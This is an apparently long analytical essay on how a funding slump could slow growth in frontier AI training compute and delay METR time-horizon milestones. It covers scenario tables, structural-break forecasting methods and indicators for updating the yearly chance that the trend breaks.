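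The three slower cases differ by less than a factor of five, but even the mildest ends a factor of 55 below the trend. A forecast for 2030 therefore depends much more on whether the trend breaks than on how badly it breaks.

These figures assume that spending on the largest run moves in line with hyperscaler capex, that runs stay the same length, and that chips keep improving at their recent pace. If price-performance improved only 1.35× a year, the rate Epoch AI used in its study of run length, the 11× would fall to 7.6×.

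Developers could soften the loss by moving chips from other work to training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that training takes about a tenth of the compute OpenAI uses for research and development (R&D) and experiments take the rest. A developer that raised training's share from 10% to 30% would triple its largest run, turning 11× into 34×. But it could do this only once, and even stopping all experiments would gain only a factor of ten, well short of 55.

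A slump could also make compute cheaper. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* points out that companies with enough money and conviction to get through a crash could buy computing power for cents on the dollar. If compute rents halved, the same budget would pay for a training run twice as large. A company that survived could then end up well above the figures in the table, although the industry as a whole would not.

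### From compute to capability

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress. They measure progress with the time horizon metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model should have a 50% chance of completing, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

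In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C).

C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. If researchers find a method that gets the same result from half the compute, A doubles. Algorithms improve according to a standard equation from the economics of ideas,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to hold steady, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, so algorithms end up growing at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

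If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two channels combine into one equation:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where growth rates are in logarithms and γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a λ/β of about 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. Doubling all R&D compute would then multiply the time horizon by about 1.85. Under this equation, a company whose compute growth halves will also see the growth of its time horizon halve.

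The estimate of γ comes from two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each built with the same methods at several sizes. On a logarithmic chart, time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line over four orders of magnitude. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each developer had divided its compute between model size and training data. The gains flattened somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence limited, and two model families can't settle how much compute matters at scales no one has reached yet.

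### A seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues based future compute up to 2030 on OpenAI's spending projection, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and then slows. They assumed growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate.

AI systems would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2029 on the old trend and in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the one-month milestone by seven years. This delay is longer because a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it has further to grow when growth slows. For the same reason, a slowdown delays harder milestones more than easier ones.

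If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays get longer. When Whitfill and colleagues refitted the model with diminishing returns to compute, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

OpenAI's projection has changed a lot since then. By February 2026, it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026). A few months earlier, Sam Altman had put the company's infrastructure commitments at $1.4 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*. In July, OpenAI raised the $600 billion projection to around $750 billion, Quartz (2026) reported.

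Growth would slow even with a larger total. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the $750 billion covers 2026 to 2030, spending would have to grow about 57% a year after 2026 to use the remaining $700 billion. With chips improving 1.49× a year, OpenAI's computing power would grow about 2.3× a year, roughly half as fast as fivefold annual growth on a log scale. This slowdown is in the company's own plan, which does not include a funding reversal. Because the total includes compute for serving customers, OpenAI could expand training faster than 2.3× a year for a while.

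### What 2026 did to the model

The time horizon grew much faster in 2026 than Whitfill and colleagues assumed. Their historical trend doubles every seven months. Starting from METR's August 2025 estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, that trend would have reached a 40-hour working week around the end of 2027. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. By then GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could already finish tasks of about a working week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

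Part of the acceleration comes from a change in measurement. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Remeasurement does not explain the rest of the year's acceleration, though, and growth in training compute did not speed up to match. If horizon growth had to be proportional to compute growth, as in the model, doubling the horizon's growth rate would have required compute to grow about 25× a year.

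The factor most likely missing from a straight-line projection is AI doing AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3× to 3×, and that AI's research work probably accounted for most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

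Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left this possibility out of their main model. It treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more chips. An appendix adds human researchers as a second input. In that version, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

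The appendix's equation can be used to estimate how AI researchers would change the effect of slower compute growth. If extra research labor had doubled the speed of progress, then with fivefold compute growth and the paper's other estimates, halving compute growth would slow progress by only about 22%. The absolute loss is the same as before, but it is a smaller share of the faster progress.

That 22% is probably too low for a funding reversal, because AI researchers run on chips. A developer that cut its compute budget would have fewer chips for experiments and fewer copies of its models to design them. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the twofold speed-up came without faster compute growth, which counts against the strictest view that labor is useless without more compute. Davidson still thinks compute bottlenecks may appear later, and notes that some algorithms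 may only emerge at larger training scales.

A forecaster can bound the effect by assuming, as the severe case, that growth in the time horizon slows in full proportion to compute growth. If compute growth fell from 5× to 1.83× a year, its rate on a log scale would fall by 62%, and the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 to 9.6 months. The table starts from a one-week horizon at 50% reliability in November 2026.

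| Task length | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 9.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | summer 2027 | summer 2028 |
| One working year | summer 2028 | spring 2031 |

With the faster starting pace, a month-long horizon is delayed by one year, compared with four years in the original paper. A year-long horizon is delayed by almost three years.

These dates depend on a metric that is hard to measure accurately for long tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The new set has longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. It also found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons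 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move the dates by about four months at the current pace and by almost a year at the slower one.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem, this one with the historical slope. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so a model's horizon can grow tenfold in that range with little real improvement. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder. Models crossed the easier range during the years Whitfill and colleagues used for their ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, so the ratio may be too high for longer tasks.

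Performance on real work is also far behind the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data published by OpenAI and Google and found that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half to close at the current pace and four years at the slower one. A forecaster who cares about real work should therefore expect a funding reversal to cause a longer delay than the table shows. Naam also found that the gap had been widening since June, which would make both estimates of the time needed to close it too short.

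### Can shares crash without slowing compute?

All of this assumes that funding trouble would reduce spending on chips. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, has argued that AI shares could crash without investment falling much. The hyperscalers earn most of their money from businesses that do not depend on the AI market. Investment already made will also produce much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut in capex might take a couple of years to slow that growth. By then, further advances might have brought investors back.

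Todd was answering a reader who thought a burst bubble would hurt AI more than the dot-com crash hurt the internet. The reader argued that AI progress comes from exponential growth in compute and in the number of researchers, and that both depend on exponential growth in investment. By contrast, the reader said, losing investors would hardly have affected the iPhone, because Apple held more than $250 billion of cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

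Todd agrees that AI progress would slow a lot if compute investment fell significantly and stayed low, and the reader accepted the point about delay. They still disagree about how often a crash would lead to such a fall. Nvidia's shares lost about half their value in 2022, and the capex boom began within months. But ChatGPT's release explains much of that recovery, and a developer can't count on a similar event after the next crash.

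Todd has also conceded that the argument is weaker than it was, because companies now fund much more of their compute with debt and hyperscalers spend a much larger share of their revenue on capex. His concession matters more now that hyperscalers need outside money to keep capex growing 70% a year.

Committed chips are still a good reason to expect the slowdown to come later. If training compute stayed on trend for two more years and then grew 1.83× a year, the largest run would be 84 times its present size after four years, compared with 11 times if the slowdown began now. But 84 times is only about a seventh of the trend value, so there would still be a large shortfall by 2030.

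Todd's distinction suggests separately estimating the chance of a severe crash in AI shares and the chance that such a crash would end the spending trend. If a severe crash has a 20% chance each year, and half of such crashes would end the trend, crashes add 10 percentage points to the yearly chance of a break. Other causes, such as disappointing revenue that affects lenders before it affects share prices, add to that.

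### A yearly chance of a break

A simple model turns such a probability into a forecast. Each year, the trend breaks with probability p. Training compute grows 5× a year before a break and 1.83× a year from then on. With a p of 15%, the possible results after four years are as follows.

| When the trend breaks | Probability | Compute after four years |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 15% | 11× |
| Second year | 13% | 31× |
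| Third year | 11% | 84× |
| Fourth year | 9% | 229× |
| No break | 52% | 625× |

The chance of no break is 0.85⁴, or 52%, so the straight line is the most likely result but almost as likely to be wrong as right. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the results and converts back, is about 171×. The ordinary average is 362× because the large outcomes dominate it. Compute forecasts are usually about orders of magnitude, so the geometric mean is the better summary, although no path in the table ends at that value.

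Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, 4× to 6× a year, is a poor substitute for this calculation because it measures how precisely past data determine the slope, assuming the slope will not change. Compounded over four years, the interval gives a range of 256× to 1,296×, and every path with a break ends below that range. If the yearly chance of a break is 15%, a forecaster who reports the interval as the uncertainty about 2030 leaves out 48% of the probability.

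| Yearly chance of a break | Chance of staying on trend for four years | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 625× | 388× |
| 10% | 66% | 625× | 252× |
| 15% | 52% | 625× | 171× |
| 20% | 41% | 229× | 121× |
| 30% | 24% | 31× | 67× |

The straight line stays the median forecast only while the chance of no break is above one half. Over T years, that requires

p < 1 − 0.5^(1/T).

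The limit is 29% for two years, about 16% for four years, and less than 7% for ten years. The same belief about investors can therefore support a straight-line projection to 2028 but rule out one to 2036.

### Setting the number

Past booms and the compute record give rough estimates of the yearly chance that the trend breaks. The three largest investment upswings in the British railway and US telecom records lasted 13 years in total, and each ended with investment falling by more than half, which implies a yearly chance of 3/13, or 23%. That is probably too high, because both industries are remembered for their busts. Frontier training compute has had one well-supported break since 2010, or about 6% a year, which probably understates the chance of a funding reversal because developers depended little on outside money for most of those years.

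The 15% in the example is about halfway between these anchors. Nothing in the data singles out the midpoint, and a reasonable forecaster could choose 8% or 25%. In the table above, raising this figure from 10% to 20% lowers the chance of staying on trend from 66% to 41% and halves the geometric mean.

The chance of a break may also vary from year to year. Signed contracts and committed loans make a break in 2027 less likely than one in 2029, when companies will need money that no one has yet promised. If the chance were 5% in the first year, 15% in the second and 20% in each of the next two, the probability of staying on trend for four years would still be 52%. But the chance of ending near 11× would fall from 15% to 5%, and the geometric mean would rise to about 210×.

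### Models in which the boom can return

In a more general version of this model, the economy can switch back. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series and the Business Cycle*, described US output as moving between growth and contraction, with a fixed chance of leaving each state in any quarter. Hamilton estimated that growth had about a 90% chance of continuing into the next quarter and contraction about a 75% chance, so expansions lasted about ten quarters on average and contractions about four. No one observes the state directly, so economists use the model to estimate the probability of each state from the data so far.

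The version with no recovery assumes that the slow state lasts forever. If compute growth instead had a 25% chance of returning to 5× in each slow year, the geometric mean after four years would rise from 171× to about 227×, while the chance of four unbroken years of fast growth would stay at 52%. Over a long period, compute growth would be in the fast state 62.5% of the time and average about 3.4× a year. A regime-switching model with recovery therefore also projects a straight line in the long run, but a flatter one than the line through the boom years.

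The version with a chance of recovery makes sense if a supply shortage caused the slowdown, but after a funding reversal, the version with no recovery may be more accurate over four years.

Hamilton estimated his switching probabilities from more than 30 years of quarterly output data covering several recessions. The AI record contains no funding reversal, so the probabilities for AI have to come from other industries or from judgment.

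### What forecasting research recommends

Clements and Hendry, in *Forecasting Non-Stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), argue that most serious failures of economic forecasts come from shifts in the underlying average or trend, and much less from small errors in estimating the model. After such a shift, a model that fitted the past well keeps missing in the same direction because it pulls the forecast back to the old line. They recommend methods that adapt, such as starting the projection from the latest observation instead of from the fitted line. If the largest training run at the end of 2026 were half its trend size, this method would halve every later figure in the forecast.

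Another option is to project from recent growth instead of the long-run average. This shows a break in the trend sooner but is also more sensitive to noise. A forecaster who extended the 84% capex growth of the third quarter of 2026 for four years would project spending at 11.5 times its present level, compared with 8.4 times on the 70% trend.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, studied how much old data to keep after a break. Data from before the break bias the forecast toward the old slope, but dropping them leaves few observations, so the new slope is very uncertain. They showed that keeping some old data can reduce the typical error. They also considered averaging forecasts from several starting dates, which avoids having to date the break exactly.

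The slowdown from 5× to 2.5× a year that takes two or three years to detect in model data illustrates this. With five frontier models a year and typical scatter of a factor of two, the standard error of the new slope after one year is about 1.08 log units, larger than the change of 0.69 itself. A forecaster who kept the old slope would usually do better than one who trusted only the new models. After two years the standard error is 0.38, and the new models win. If w is the weight on the new slope, the value that minimizes the expected squared error is

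w = d² / (d² + s²),

where d is the size of the change and s is the standard error of the new slope. This gives a weight of 29% after one year and 76% after two. In practice no one knows d in advance, which is why averaging over starting dates is useful.

The choice of starting date already affects projections of AI compute. Epoch AI's preferred estimate of growth in frontier compute after 2018 was 4.2× a year, and its current estimate for language models since 2020 is 5× a year. Over four years, these rates compound to 311× and 625×.

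These methods help a forecaster recover after a break but not anticipate one. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) also allow for new breaks during the forecast period, using past breaks to estimate how often they come and how large they are. The yearly-chance model is a crude version of this that uses judgment instead of estimated frequencies.

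### A procedure for forecasters

1. **Define the break so that someone else could check it.** For example, the trend has broken if the compute of the largest training run grows less than 3× a year over two years. Say whether the definition covers every cause or only funding.
2. **Start from the last solid observation.** The largest run in Epoch AI's overview is Grok 4, from July 2025. At 15% a year, there was about a 21% chance that the trend would break in the 17 months since then. Capex has stayed on trend, which makes an unseen funding break much less likely than that, but a forecaster should not set the chance to zero.
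3. **Choose a yearly chance for each year.** Start between 6% and 23%, and put less of the risk in years that signed contracts cover.
4. **Choose the growth after a break.** The cash-flow case gives 1.83× a year and flat spending gives 1.49×. Add a chance of recovery if a supply shortage could be the cause.
5. **Work out the whole distribution.** Report the chance of staying on trend, the median and the low end. With the constant 15%, the forecast for four years ahead would read: a 52% chance of about 625×, a 33% chance of between 31× and 229×, and a 15% chance of about 11×.
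6. **Convert to capability separately.** Use full proportionality for the severe case and a smaller effect, such as the 22% slowdown for halved compute growth, for the mild one.
7. **Repeat every quarter and keep the old forecasts.** Otherwise no one can tell whether the probabilities were any good.

Most of this analysis is unnecessary for forecasts shorter than two years. If the trend has a 15% chance of ending each year, it has a 72% chance of lasting two years, and chips already committed probably make that chance higher.

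### When to change the yearly chance

Some indicators should move the probability more than others. The most useful ones reveal whether companies and lenders are making new promises.

| Indicator | Raise the chance if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' purchase commitments | they stop growing while capex continues | they grow as fast as capex |
| Total AI revenue | it grows 2× a year or less | it keeps growing 3× or more |
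| Supplier guarantees | a guarantor has to pay, or lenders demand wider cover | lenders accept new deals without guarantees |
| Developers' fundraising | rounds close well below target | developers raise money before they need it |
| AI servers and chip rents | servers go unsold while chip sales slow | rents fall while chip sales grow quickly |
| Data center landlords | they fail to renew short-term loans | they sign tenants before building |

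The last row comes from a warning by the venture capitalist Alex Davis (Fortune, 2025). Davis distinguishes companies that will use their own data centers from "speculative landlords", who rely on short-term financing and on customers who may never arrive. Because short-term loans must be renewed, a change in lenders' willingness to lend should affect these landlords before it affects hyperscalers. Their failure would matter mainly as a warning sign, because stronger buyers could take over their chips and buildings.

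A forecaster can put a number on an indicator by estimating how much more often it appears in the year before a break than in other years. If fundraising rounds fall short twice as often before a break, a failed round doubles the odds of one. A 15% chance of a break is odds of 0.15 to 0.85, or 0.18, and doubling them gives 0.35, a probability of 26%. At 26% a year, a break within four years is more likely than not, so the straight line is no longer the median forecast. An indicator that appears half as often before a break would lower 15% to about 8%.

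The adjustments should not simply be multiplied when several indicators move together. A revenue disappointment can cause a failed funding round, a fall in rents and a landlord's default within the same month, and counting all four as independent evidence would raise a 15% probability to 74%. OpenAI's stalled revenue and smaller funding round are a current example of two indicators with largely the same cause.

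A quarter-point rise in the Fed's interest rate calls for almost no adjustment to a straight-line projection, because it barely changes the yearly cost of chips. A fall in Nvidia's share price calls for little more, unless it spreads to the developers and landlords who need to raise money.
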